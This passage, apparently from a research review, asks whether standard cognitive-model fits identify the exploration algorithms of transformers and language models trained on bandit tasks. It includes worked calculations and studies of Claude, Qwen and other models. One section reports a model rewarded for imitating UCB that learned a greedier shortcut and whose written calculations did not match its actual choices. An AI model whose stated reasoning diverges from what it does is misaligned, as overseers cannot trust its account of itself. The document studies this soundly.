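The change removes the mechanism that makes UCB return to neglected options. With a constant of 0.5 in both formulas, UCB's bonus for an option that the agent has pulled twice rises from 0.54 at trial 10 to 0.76 at trial 100. In the variant, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the agent pulls the option again. Suppose the agent has spent the other 98 trials on a second option, whose bonus is 0.11 under either formula. UCB will return to the first option if its average is less than 0.65 below the second's, while the variant will return only if the gap is less than 0.26. If the agent keeps choosing the second option, that option's bonus shrinks, and the variant's threshold rises toward 0.37 but never passes it. UCB's threshold grows without bound, so UCB eventually returns however large the gap is.

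The variant predicted the model's choices better than true UCB did. When the model's choice differed from the variant's prediction, the model chose the option with the highest average more than 86% of the time. The model trained on Bernoulli bandits learned another formula, with a bonus of C/√N, which also doesn't grow while an option goes unchosen.

Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that rewarding the model for imitation favored greedy choices. As a task goes on, UCB mostly picks the option with the highest average. Over the first 50 trials, the length of a training episode, it did so 83% of the time. An agent that never explored would therefore match about 83% of UCB's choices on UCB's own histories. The trained model matched UCB on more than 80% of trials over the same period, so its match rate alone is weak evidence that it had learned how UCB explores.

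Short training episodes may also have hidden the difference between the formulas. In a published example, the model sets C to 1 rather than 0.5. For an option pulled twice, the variant's bonus is then 0.74, close to the teacher's 0.70 at trial 50. The teacher's bonus rises to 0.84 by trial 300, but no training episode was that long.

The model imitated UCB successfully by the usual measures. Over 300 trials, it chose the best option 85.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for UCB, and earned slightly more. However, in 9.4% of runs (6 of 64) it never returned to the best option after trial 150, compared with 4.7% (3 of 64) for UCB. These counts are small, so the formula is better evidence that the model tends to stop exploring.

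Even the formula in the explanations does not exactly match what the model calculated. In the example with C = 1, the bonus for an option pulled twice should be √(ln 3 / 2), or 0.741. The model wrote 0.549, which is the value without the square root. It made the same mistake for three of the five options, and its figures for the other two don't match the formula with or without the square root. Early in training, the model had written the correct UCB formula but often miscalculated it. Chen, Chen and colleagues think the reward signal may then have penalized the formula for arithmetic errors.

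They also trained models by supervised learning on worked UCB calculations, which is closer to Algorithm Distillation. These models followed UCB more closely on familiar tasks. But the model trained only on wins and losses made errors on negative rewards, and its choices then often didn't match the scores it had calculated. In one Gaussian setting, it failed to choose the option it had scored highest 78% of the time. So a model's written calculation can be a poor guide to how it chooses.

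The results don't transfer directly to AD or DPT. The Qwen models had already learned about UCB from ordinary text, reasoned in words, and received a summary that left out the order of trials. A small transformer that takes the raw history as input can fail in different ways. The study shows only that rewarding a model for matching a known algorithm doesn't guarantee that it learns the algorithm, even when the prompt contains everything the algorithm needs.

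### What researchers can know about a trained network

Researchers know the source algorithm exactly in AD, and they know the ideal result of training for DPT. They can't infer the trained network's policy from either, so they have to measure it.

Testing whether a small network runs a particular algorithm is much easier than testing whether a person does. Researchers can give the network any history and read its choice probabilities directly. They can also give it two histories that differ in a single reward, which is impossible with a participant who has already seen one of them.

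Researchers can't check every history. With two options that win or lose, there are about 16.8 million histories of 12 trials. If the network met the first condition exactly, its policy for these histories would consist of only 455 probabilities, one for each combination of wins and losses on the two options. Real networks may not meet it, so researchers also have to sample different orders of the same wins and losses. They should draw many of these histories from the experiment they plan to fit, since a network may be close to Thompson sampling on typical histories and far from it on unusual ones.

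The first condition is also a useful test for networks trained to imitate UCB, although UCB is not a posterior sampler. Apart from ties, UCB's choice depends only on how often the agent has tried each option and each option's average reward, so reordering the trials should not change the choices of a network that copies UCB faithfully. Chen, Du and colleagues did not test AD networks, so it is not known whether those networks would pass.

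Even a complete table of choice probabilities would not show how the network computes them. Showing that requires evidence from the weights, as in the work on temporal-difference learning, or from interventions like those in Fang and Rajan's maze study. Researchers can check whether a fit found the right update rule without this evidence, but they need to compare the fit with the network's measured policy, because knowing which algorithm the network was trained on is not enough.

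## Whether the right algorithm would win a model comparison

Trained transformers deviate measurably from posterior sampling, but even if a network ran its intended algorithm perfectly, a standard fit could select the wrong model. The three examples below show how, using calculations about ideal networks rather than experiments.

In all three, the standard candidate is the Rescorla-Wagner model with softmax, which has a fixed learning rate α and a fixed inverse temperature β.

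### Growing certainty looks like falling noise

Take a DPT network trained on tasks with two options that win or lose, where all success rates are equally common. By Lee and colleagues' theorem, the ideal network is a Thompson sampler with uniform priors. Suppose option A has 3 wins and 1 loss, and option B has 1 win and 1 loss. Their success rates then have the distributions Beta(4, 2) and Beta(2, 2), and the network chooses A with the probability that A is better:

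$$\int_0^1 20x^3(1-x)\,(3x^2-2x^3)\,dx = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.714$$

The first part of the integrand is the density of A's success rate at x, and the part in the second brackets is the probability that B's success rate is below x.

Some trials later, A has 7 wins and 3 losses, and B has 3 wins and 3 losses. The posterior means, which are the network's best estimates of the success rates, are still 0.667 for A and 0.5 for B, but the estimates are now more certain, and the probability of choosing A is 0.780.

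Softmax uses only the difference between the values, here 1/6, so with a fixed β it predicts the same probability for both histories. To match the network, β would need to be 6 ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's probability of choosing A. The table adds a third, longer history with the same posterior means.

| A's wins and losses | B's wins and losses | Ideal DPT chooses A | β that softmax needs |
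|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.714 | 5.5 |
| 7 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.780 | 7.6 |
| 15 and 7 | 7 and 7 | 0.858 | 10.8 |

The network's choices become more consistent over trials because its estimates become more certain. A researcher who fitted early and late trials separately would conclude that the choices had become less noisy, even though the network has no noise setting. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, which fits both UCB and Thompson sampling to people's choices, describes overall uncertainty in the Thompson model as "a more refined version of a decision temperature".

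A few hundred choices might not reveal the error. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of choices made after the first two histories in the table. The best softmax model then predicts 0.747 for both, and Thompson sampling gains an average of 0.0028 in log-likelihood per choice over softmax. The total difference would reach 3 after about 1,050 choices, making the data about 20 times as probable under Thompson sampling as under softmax.

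Other histories are far more informative. In the first section's example, A and B had average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and Thompson sampling chose A with probability 0.62 after 12 tries in total and 0.92 after 200. A softmax model of those averages would have to give A the same probability in both cases, about 0.77, because the averages are the same. Thompson sampling would gain an average of 0.071 nats of log-likelihood per choice over the softmax model and reach the same lead after about 42 choices.

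Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, ran fits of this kind on simulated algorithms. They wanted to compare how people and language models explore, and they checked what their fitted parameters would mean for agents that work differently. They generated choices from Thompson sampling, UCB and a rule called ε-greedy, which usually takes the option that looks best but sometimes picks at random. None of the three belonged to the family of models they fitted. In the largest of their softmax models, the choice probability depends on

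$$\beta\,\left[\,Q_k + \phi\, S_k + \rho\, \mathbb{1}(\text{option } k \text{ was the last choice})\,\right]$$

where Q is the estimated value of an option, S is the uncertainty about it, φ is a bonus for uncertain options and ρ is a tendency to repeat the last choice.

The fitted β for Thompson sampling was low, as it would be for a noisy learner. The values in this model already came from a Bayesian learner, so the mismatch is probably in the choice rule. All three algorithms also appeared to have a tendency to repeat choices, although none has this tendency built in. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms staying with an option until new rewards change their estimates. For Thompson sampling, the fixed β may also contribute. As the algorithm becomes more certain, it repeats its choices more often than a fixed β predicts, and a positive ρ can account for the difference.

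Zhang and colleagues had also run a parameter recovery test on choices simulated from their own model. The test recovered the true values accurately, but it could not have revealed either problem.

### A learning rate that falls

The second mismatch concerns how the network updates its estimates. With uniform priors, the posterior mean of an option's success rate is (1 + wins) / (2 + tries). It can be written as a Rescorla-Wagner update in which the learning rate depends on n, the number of times the agent has tried the option:

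$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n+2}\,(r_n - m_{n-1})$$

The learning rate is 1/3 for the first reward, 1/4 for the second, 1/5 for the third and 1/12 for the tenth. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar equivalence for a symmetric task with two options, covering both the Bayesian estimate and the decisions based on it. A Bayesian learner and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with the right falling rate can therefore be the same update rule written in two ways. If both were on the list, their predictions would tie, and neither would be a wrong answer.

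A model with a fixed learning rate makes different predictions from the ideal DPT because it gives recent rewards more weight. Suppose α is 0.3 and the starting value is 0.5. A win followed by a loss moves the value to 0.65 and then 0.455, while a loss followed by a win moves it to 0.35 and then 0.545. The ideal DPT ends at 0.5 in both cases.

If the agent has never tried the other option, the ideal DPT chooses each option with probability 0.5 after either order. With β = 5, the Rescorla-Wagner model chooses the tried option with probability 0.444 after the first order and 0.556 after the second. Thompson sampling's lead in log-likelihood over Rescorla-Wagner therefore grows by about 0.006 per choice and reaches 3 after roughly 475 choices.

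Giving the model separate learning rates for wins and losses, a common extension, would not remove this order effect. From a starting value of 0.5, the gap between the two final values equals the product of the two rates, which is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 in the example. The gap disappears only if one of the rates is zero.

### A mixture that matches none of its sources

The third example concerns Algorithm Distillation. Suppose half the training histories come from a Rescorla-Wagner learner with α = 0.1 and half from one with α = 0.9. Both learners have β = 5 and starting values of 0.5, and the histories don't show which learner produced them.

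The transformer chooses A on its first trial and wins. After this win, the slow learner values A at 0.55 and repeats the choice with probability 0.562, while the fast learner values it at 0.95 and repeats with probability 0.905. The first choice was a coin flip for both learners, so it can't be used to tell which one to imitate. In Lin and colleagues' framework, the ideal network predicts the average of what the possible sources would do. Applied to this mixture, which they don't discuss, that rule gives a repeat probability of 0.733. With β = 5, a single Rescorla-Wagner learner matches this only if its learning rate is about 0.40, which neither source used.

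The network's next choice is also evidence about which learner it should imitate. If it repeats A, the probability that it should imitate the fast learner rises from 0.5 to 0.62, because the fast learner was more likely to repeat. If this second try loses, the ideal network chooses A again with probability 0.261, whereas a learner with α = 0.40 and β = 5 would do so with probability 0.399.

Changing β doesn't solve the problem. To match both 0.733 and 0.261, a single learner would need a learning rate of about 1.03, above the maximum of 1. A learner with α = 1 and β just above 2 comes close to both, but its value for an option depends only on that option's last reward. After two wins in a row, it would still repeat its choice with probability 0.733, compared with 0.805 for the ideal network.

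Over a complete run, however, a network that conditions on every earlier trial in the run behaves as if it had picked one of the two learners at random at the start and imitated it throughout. This is because the product of its successive choice probabilities equals the average of the probabilities that the two learners assign to the run. Separate fits to long runs would find learning rates near 0.1 in about half of them and near 0.9 in the rest. A single rate fitted to all the runs would fall between these values.

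### What changes when the right model is on the list

On average, no model can have a higher log-likelihood than the true choice probabilities. Thompson sampling with uniform priors would therefore beat the standard model in the first two examples if it were one of the candidates and the data included enough choices for which the two models predict different probabilities.

The candidate can be an approximation. The first section gave a simple formula for Thompson sampling with two options whose estimates are normally distributed. For the first two histories in the table above, that formula gives 0.720 and 0.784 instead of the exact 0.714 and 0.780. Detecting the difference in a fit would take a huge number of choices. No equally simple formula exists for more than two options, because an option has to beat all the others to be chosen. *Human complex exploration strategies* handles three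 options by integrating over two pairwise differences at once.

The third example is harder to fix because the source algorithm is already on the list of candidates. Both learners are Rescorla-Wagner models, yet no single Rescorla-Wagner model matches the network's average behavior. The researcher has to fit each run separately or add a candidate that mixes two learners.

Which algorithm should win also depends on how the researcher selects actions from the network's output. Suppose A has 3 wins and 1 loss, and B has 1 win and 1 loss. If DPT always took its most probable action, as Lee and colleagues have it do with a fixed record, it would choose A every time. Thompson sampling would give 100 such choices a log-likelihood of −33.6, while a greedy rule that chooses the highest-valued option 99% of the time would give them −1.0. The greedy rule would correctly win the comparison, even though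 the network and its training are the same.

Imperfect training labels can change the target too. In the more practical version of DPT that Lin and colleagues analyze, the expert estimates the best action from the complete record. Suppose it picks the option with the highest average reward at the end. If the complete record shows that A won 6 of 10 tries and B won 1 of 2, the label is always A, so an ideal network given that record would always choose A, while a Thompson sampler would choose A with probability 0.62. Lin and colleagues' guarantee for this version excludes such cases by assuming that the expert's estimates follow nearly the same probabilities as Thompson sampling.

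Models of human choice often use a version of UCB that differs from the textbook algorithm. Its bonus is proportional to the agent's uncertainty about an option, so if the reward probabilities don't change, the bonus stays the same for as long as the agent ignores the option. The textbook bonus keeps growing during that time, so a transformer that copied textbook UCB perfectly would not match the model called "UCB" among a psychologist's candidates.

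The fit might still indicate roughly the right strategy. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the fit gave UCB a large uncertainty bonus, although UCB's own bonus has a different form from the fitted model's. But the fitted β fell as the constant in UCB's bonus increased, so the fit partly treated stronger exploration by a deterministic rule as noise.

### Choosing data that expose a wrong model

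If the right model is missing from the list, the researcher needs data in which the remaining models fail visibly. The task in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* separates the effects of value and uncertainty. Participants chose between two options, each labeled safe or risky. Within a block of trials, a safe option always paid the same amount, while a risky one paid varying amounts around a fixed average.

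UCB favors a risky option over a safe one of equal value. Thompson sampling chooses more randomly between two risky options than between two safe ones with the same difference in value. A softmax rule with fixed β that uses only the values predicts neither effect.

The researchers also fitted a formula that contains all three strategies:

$$p(1) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\, RU + w_3 \frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

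V is the difference in estimated value, RU is the difference in uncertainty between the options, and TU is their total uncertainty. The first term captures choice by value alone (as in softmax), the second captures UCB, and the third captures Thompson sampling. For an ideal DPT trained on options whose rewards and average rewards are both normally distributed, the fitted w₃ should be close to 1 and the other two weights close to 0.

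The 31 participants showed a mixture of UCB and Thompson sampling. All three weights were significantly above zero, and the combined model fitted better than either strategy alone. However, directly comparing choices between two risky options with choices between two safe ones gave only weak evidence for the extra randomness (p = 0.07), with more than 9,000 choices analysed. An ideal Thompson sampler should show a clearer effect than people who rely only partly on total uncertainty.

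Choices among three options can distinguish Thompson sampling from softmax without an estimate of β. As *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out, Thompson sampling with two options and normally distributed estimates always favors the option with the higher estimated value, but it may not with more options. In a variant of the first section's example, three options have won 600 of 1,000 tries, 450 of 1,000, and 2 of 5. The third has a lower estimated value than the second, but Thompson sampling still chooses it about 18% of the time and almost never chooses the second. Softmax chooses the second more often than the third at any β above zero.

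A researcher can also use the candidate models to choose the experiment. *ATLAS* (2026) describes an automated system for identifying unknown learning agents from their choices on bandits with wins and losses. In each cycle, the system builds a set of candidate models, designs the experiment for which their predictions differ most, runs it, and adds the results to its data.

This method works best if the candidates make different mistakes. Two softmax models with different fixed learning rates both predict that the order of rewards matters and that uncertainty doesn't affect choice. An experiment designed to distinguish them might not include the comparisons that would show both are wrong. ATLAS could avoid this problem because it can generate new models between experiments instead of relying on a fixed list.

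### Recovering neural networks from simulated choices

A model comparison may fail to pick the true model even when that model is among the candidates and there is a lot of data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this on a task without rewards, in which people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. The candidates were 20 neural networks trained on images, each representing a photograph as a long list of numbers.

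Researchers often adapt such networks to human judgments by fitting a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes these numbers. For a network with 1,024 numbers per image, the most flexible version has more than a million adjustable weights. Predictions come from a softmax over the similarities between the three images.

Avitan and Golan fitted all 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments. They then adjusted the randomness of each network's choices to make them as consistent as people's, which agreed with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time. In each simulation, one adapted network generated judgments of new triplets. They fitted all 20 candidates, including the one that had generated the data, to these judgments from scratch. The winner was the candidate that best predicted judgments of images left out of the fit.

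The model comparison was simulated 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data, with each of the 20 networks generating the data 30 times. Random guessing would have picked the right network 5% of the time.

| Simulated judgments | How often the right network won |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Less than 20% |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

The errors were systematic. One network, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, repeatedly won on data from other networks. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated. When Avitan and Golan added 10 more networks, the rate of recovering the true network leveled off near 70%. Even when the comparison only had to identify the type of training the true network had received, it was right just 73.7% of the time.

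Avitan and Golan's analysis suggests that these failures arose because the transformation itself made the networks' representations more alike. Networks that had changed a lot to fit the human data were especially hard to recover. Overfitting alone doesn't explain the failures, since every candidate had to predict judgments of new images. Differences in the number of adjustable weights don't explain them either, because recovery didn't improve when all the networks had the same number.

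Flexible fitting also nearly erased the difference between two networks on the real human data. Without any fitting, ViT L/16 predicted 53.7% of judgments and CLIP ResNet-50 predicted 47.8%. With the full transformation, the figures were 59.3% and 59.6%. Across the simulations, more flexible fits likewise gave more accurate predictions but made it harder to identify the right network.

The recovery rates themselves don't carry over to bandit tasks. A Rescorla-Wagner model has two parameters rather than a million, so it is much less able to reproduce a rival model's choices. Duffin and colleagues' fit selected the right learning model in 78.5% to 99.6% of simulations, with only four candidates and far fewer choices. The image judgments also don't depend on earlier trials, so they contain no information about how an agent learns. In a bandit task, researchers can examine how choices change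 after particular sequences of rewards. Avitan and Golan used randomly selected triplets and suggest that images chosen so that the networks' predictions differ would help.

The problem of flexible candidates is more likely to carry over. A researcher dissatisfied with the standard model might add a falling learning rate, a changing β and a tendency to repeat choices, or use a small neural network as a candidate. Each would improve predictions for an ideal DPT, but could also help the wrong model imitate Thompson sampling. Accurate predictions of new choices would then be weaker evidence that the fit had found the right update rule.

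As in any recovery test, the true model was always among the candidates. If a trained transformer only approximates its intended algorithm, the candidates may not include the true model.

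## What fitted parameters mean when the right algorithm is missing from the list

A behavioral fit returns parameter values even when no candidate model describes the agent's update rule. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) give the closest example of such values from a transformer trained to learn in context, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They trained a network on two-option bandits, fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to its choices, and interpreted the fitted learning rates as a description of how it learns.

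The study did not use AD or DPT. Its network learned from its own rewards, so it had no source algorithm to copy and no best actions to predict. The study also didn't compare the network's choices with those of a known algorithm, so it shows what result a standard fit gives for such a network but not whether that result is correct.

### Optimism in Claude and in a trained transformer

The main candidate was a Rescorla-Wagner model with two learning rates, one for rewards that are better than expected and one for rewards that are worse:

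$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases} \alpha^{+}(r - V) & \text{if } r > V \\ \alpha^{-}(r - V) & \text{if } r < V \end{cases}$$

If α⁺ is larger than α⁻, the model learns more from good news than from bad news, which psychologists call an optimism bias.

Schubert and colleagues first tested Claude 1.3, a now-outdated language model. The prompt described four casinos, each with two slot machines. Both machines paid off 25% of the time in one casino and 75% of the time in another. In the other two casinos, one machine paid off 25% of the time and the other 75%. Claude visited each casino 24 times, for 96 trials in total, and the researchers ran the task 50 times. The two-rate model fitted better than the ordinary one, with average learning rates of 0.87 for positive prediction errors and 0.10 for negative ones.

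With these rates, a single win moves the learner's value most of the way to its maximum. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and the value starts at 0.5, one win raises it to 0.935. It then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5.

The published version of the paper gives similar rates for Claude 1.2 (0.86 and 0.08). Schubert and colleagues also found the asymmetry in seven other language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2.

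The researchers then used meta-reinforcement learning to train a transformer to maximize its reward across many different bandits. Each machine's win probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then fixed the network's weights and gave it the same tasks as Claude. It performed better than both Claude and the human participants of earlier studies. The two-rate model again fitted better, with an average posterior probability of 0.99, and its fitted rates again showed optimism.

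This probability compares only the two candidates. For a run of 96 choices, a value of 0.99 means that adding a second learning rate raised the log-likelihood by about 6.9. That is strong evidence that a single fixed learning rate is inadequate, but it doesn't show that two fixed rates are correct.

Another task also showed what the unchosen machine would have paid. For that machine the asymmetry reversed, and losses changed its value more than wins did. A model with two learning rates fitted both Claude and the transformer better than one with four. The first rate applied to outcomes that supported the choice (a win on the chosen machine or a loss on the unchosen one), and the second applied to outcomes that counted against it. The two rates differed even more in the transformer than in Claude.

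The last task mixed free choices with forced ones, in which the agent saw the result of a choice it had not made. The forced choices sampled both machines equally often. A model with a single learning rate for forced outcomes beat a model with two, with a posterior probability of 0.77 for Claude and 0.85 for the transformer. Learning from free choices remained optimistic, and Claude's learning rates were 0.35 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.08 for worse-than-expected ones.

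### Whether the asymmetry is rational

Schubert and colleagues argue that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks. Earlier simulations found that Rescorla-Wagner agents can earn more reward with unequal learning rates than with equal ones, but those simulations considered only a narrow class of agents. A network trained to maximize reward isn't restricted to that class. If it is close to optimal and still looks asymmetric, the asymmetry is presumably part of a good solution.

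*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes how a bias could help. It can push the estimated values of two options further apart, so that an agent with noisy choices picks the better one more often. Whether this happens depends on how often the options pay. If an agent keeps trying an option that wins with probability p, the average value in the two-rate model settles at

$$V = \frac{\alpha^{+} p}{\alpha^{+} p + \alpha^{-}(1-p)}$$

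The table applies this formula to Claude's fitted rates of 0.87 and 0.10.

| Win probabilities of the two options | True difference | Difference in learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Optimism this strong helps an agent tell the options apart only when wins are rare. In the two casinos where one machine was better than the other, it would more than halve the difference in learned value for an agent that kept trying both. An agent that soon stopped trying the worse machine might not suffer much. In simulations that Schubert and colleagues cite in the published version, optimism likewise works best when rewards are rare, and pessimism when they are common.

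The argument also depends on the network being nearly optimal. Schubert and colleagues inferred this from earlier theory and experiments on meta-reinforcement learning and did not test it on their own agents. The network did better than Claude and people, but that is weak evidence of optimality. Training also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per trial, so with four casinos in random order, a reward on the next visit to the same casino counted half as much, on average, as an immediate one. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore explore less than one that maximized its total winnings.

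The main problem with the argument is that a Bayes-optimal learner with uniform priors would, at any point in this setting, have the same learning rate for wins and losses. So the closer the network is to optimal, the harder it is to take the two fitted learning rates literally.

### How equal counting can look like optimism

Alternatively, the network may weigh wins and losses equally but make smaller updates as it gains experience. A model with fixed learning rates can't represent this, so fitting it may produce unequal rates that compensate.

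Suppose a Bayesian learner with uniform priors wins several times on one machine and then loses once. The table shows the rates the two-rate model would need to match the learner's estimates just before and just after the loss.

| Wins before the loss | Estimate before the loss | Estimate after the loss | α⁺ needed | α⁻ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
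| 10 | 0.917 | 0.846 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

After 10 wins, the fitted model needs a learning rate for wins about twice its rate for losses, even though the learner treats wins and losses alike. This is because the rate for wins has to fit the whole run, including the large early updates, while the rate for losses has to fit only one small update at the end.

A run of losses followed by a win would instead make the learner look pessimistic. If an agent chose at random, and wins were as common as losses overall, the two kinds of run would balance out. But an agent that seeks reward stays with machines that often win and leaves those that don't, so it gets more runs of wins than of losses.

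The same reasoning could explain the results for unchosen machines and forced choices. In those tasks, the machines paid off 90% and 60% of the time in half the blocks, and 40% and 10% in the other half. An agent that always chose the better machine would win on 65% of trials on average. The machine it rejected would have won on 35%, and forced choices would win on 50%. A learner that counts every outcome equally could therefore look optimistic about chosen machines, pessimistic about unchosen ones and neutral about forced choices, which is the pattern Schubert and colleagues found.

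However, this calculation uses selected histories and is not a fit. Losses on a machine's first few tries would raise the fitted learning rate for losses, because the learner's updates are still large then. The value of exploration could also work against apparent optimism, because each try leaves less to learn about a machine and so makes it less attractive after a win as well as after a loss. Counting wins and losses equally can't by itself explain Claude's learning rate of 0.87 for wins, since the Bayesian learner's own rate never exceeds 1/3.

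Fitting the models to a simulated Bayesian learner would show how much asymmetry to expect, but the preprint doesn't report such a fit. Schubert and colleagues mention in a footnote to the published version that other researchers have used Bayesian models for such tasks.

A study of people offers indirect support for the alternative. Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, fitted two models to the choices of 113 students in a gambling task with four decks of cards. With fixed learning rates, the rate was significantly higher for positive prediction errors than for negative ones. When the rates could change over time, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.94). But these rates changed with the size of recent prediction errors rather than simply falling with experience. The result shows that the asymmetry depends on the model, but it doesn't establish which model is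 right, because neither was clearly better for the group as a whole.

### Choice repetition mistaken for asymmetry

An agent that repeats its choices out of habit can also look optimistic. It often stays with an option after a loss, and a model without a habit term can fit this behavior only with parameters that give losses little effect.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, demonstrated the problem with simulated agents. One set of agents had a learning rate of 0.5 for both wins and losses, plus a tendency to repeat past choices. Fitting these agents with a two-rate model that had no repetition term produced a higher learning rate for wins. Conversely, agents with unequal learning rates and no tendency to repeat choices appeared to have one when the fitted model allowed only one learning rate.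 A model with two learning rates and a repetition term recovered the true pattern in both cases.

They then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions. In one version, participants saw only the outcome of their own choice, and the two-rate model indicated optimism, as in earlier studies. Adding a term for the most recent choice reduced the asymmetry but left it statistically significant. The asymmetry disappeared when the term covered a longer history of choices (p = 0.59). In the other version, participants also saw the outcome of the option they had rejected, and the apparent confirmation bias disappeared in the same way. An analysis that didn't assume any particular learning model found no asymmetry either.

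Sugawara and Katahira also reanalyzed two older datasets and found that the combined model did not remove every asymmetry. In the first dataset, from 20 people, the optimism disappeared in the condition where participants saw only their own outcomes. When they saw both outcomes, a confirmation bias remained but was only just significant (p = 0.03). In the second dataset, from 16 people, participants had appeared to learn more from bad news than from good, and this difference remained after the correction.

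None of the models in Schubert and colleagues' preprint has a term for repetition. This may matter even if the transformer has no habit, since Zhang and colleagues' fits indicated a habit in algorithms that have none. Without such a term, their model would have had to fit the same choices in some other way, perhaps partly through unequal learning rates.

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process might explain their fitted rates, but they add that experiments with people have not yet supported such explanations. However, Sugawara and Katahira had published an experiment three years earlier that provides at least partial support.

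### Separate learning rates are hard to estimate

Even if an agent has separate learning rates for wins and losses, a fit may not recover them well. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno, 2022) analyzed 38 people who each did a card task twice, a week apart. In the task, people choose between two cards, one winning 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the cards swap probabilities five times over 160 trials.

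One of Waltmann and colleagues' models had separate learning rates and separate inverse temperatures for wins and losses, plus a parameter for learning about the unchosen card. In a parameter recovery test, the correlation between the true and recovered learning rates for losses was 0.86 for the first session and 0.87 for the second. For wins it was only 0.73 and 0.55. A correlation of 0.55 means the estimates account for only about 30% of the variation in the true values. Waltmann and colleagues also describe recovery of the model itself as "very poor" and suggest that separate learning rates might especially harm model recovery.

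Their model had five parameters, while Schubert and colleagues' two-rate model has three, and the tasks differ. So we can't use the correlations to judge how accurate the transformer's fitted rates were. But they show why a recovery test on the same task would be useful, especially for the high fitted rate for wins, because the claim of optimism depends on it.

### Structure mistaken for noise

The noise parameter is even harder to interpret than a learning rate, because it accounts for everything the rest of the model fails to predict. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of this apparent noise is real, using data from 1,392 people on the Horizon Task, a series of short games with two slot machines. In each game, the participant makes four forced choices, followed by either one free choice or six. Exploring is more useful with six,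 because the participant can use what they learn in later choices.

The standard model for this task predicts the first free choice from the difference in average reward, a bonus for the machine with more to learn about, and a preference for one side. A noise parameter accounts for the remaining variation in choices. The fitted noise was higher in games with six free choices, which researchers usually take as a sign that people explore by choosing more randomly.

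Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network to predict the same choices. If the extra noise in long games came from patterns the standard model had missed, flexible networks should improve predictions more in long games than in short ones. The table shows the percentage of first free choices that each type of model predicted correctly. The network figures are averages over all the architectures.

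| Data used for the fit | Standard model, short games | Standard model, long games | Networks, short games | Networks, long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants pooled | 80.7 | 73.2 | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| Individual participants distinguished | 79.9 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 75.9 |
| Each participant's first game only | 88.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 75.3 |

The networks captured some structure that the standard model had treated as noise. When they could distinguish between participants, their accuracy was about two percentage points higher. The improvement was clearer in the predicted probabilities. The standard model assigned a typical probability of 0.58 to the choices people made, while the best network assigned 0.65.

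But accuracy improved about equally in short and long games, so the gap between them stayed at about six points. The gap narrowed for first games, but only because the networks did worse than the standard model, especially in short games. Luo and colleagues conclude that the extra variability in long games is substantially random, but caution that unmeasured influences, such as where participants were looking, could make predictable choices seem random.

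So the fitted noise was partly missed structure, yet the difference in noise between the two kinds of game was probably real.

### What the parameters are still good for

Parameters from a wrong model can still be useful for comparing agents. In the Horizon Task, the comparison between short and long games held up even though the standard model missed some structure. Likewise, the fits to Claude, people and the trained transformer all indicate that a loss changes later choices less than a win does. This similarity in behavior is real, whether it comes from optimism, habit or shrinking updates.

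Fitted parameters can also be stable enough to compare individuals. The model that best fitted Waltmann and colleagues' data had only one learning rate, with separate parameters for how strongly wins and losses affect behavior. These parameters were fairly consistent from one week to the next when the researchers estimated them for all participants and both sessions together, but consistency was very poor when they fitted each participant separately by maximum likelihood.

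Comparisons between agents become misleading when a wrong model's error differs from one agent to another. In the earlier example of equal counting, the loss rate needed to match the learner fell from 0.13 after 5 wins to 0.04 after 20. Two copies of the same network could seem to respond differently to losses just because one had played longer or on better machines. Waltmann and colleagues cite a similar problem in psychiatry, where errors that differ between patients and healthy people can create false differences in brain activity.

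The two-rate model can also predict choices well in histories like those used to fit it, even if its update rule is wrong. But with the rates from the last row of that table, it would lower its estimate for a new machine from 0.5 to 0.48 after a first loss, while the Bayesian learner would lower it to 0.33. A researcher could safely use the fitted rates to summarize behavior after long runs of wins, but not to predict how the agent would respond to an unfamiliar machine.

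## How to run the full test, and what it would show about language models

Calculations about ideal networks show how a standard fit could go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires an experiment. No study appears to have fitted the usual cognitive models to the choices of AD or DPT transformers and scored the results against what those networks do. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) come closest in *Agentic In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers to copy known algorithms and measured how well they did it. They also compared other trained networks with a list of candidate strategies. But they read the networks' choice probabilities directly and never fitted parameters to a record of choices.

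### The closest existing study

Wu and colleagues measured the gap between a network and an algorithm by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their choice probabilities:

$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

With two options, this is simply the difference in the probability of choosing A.

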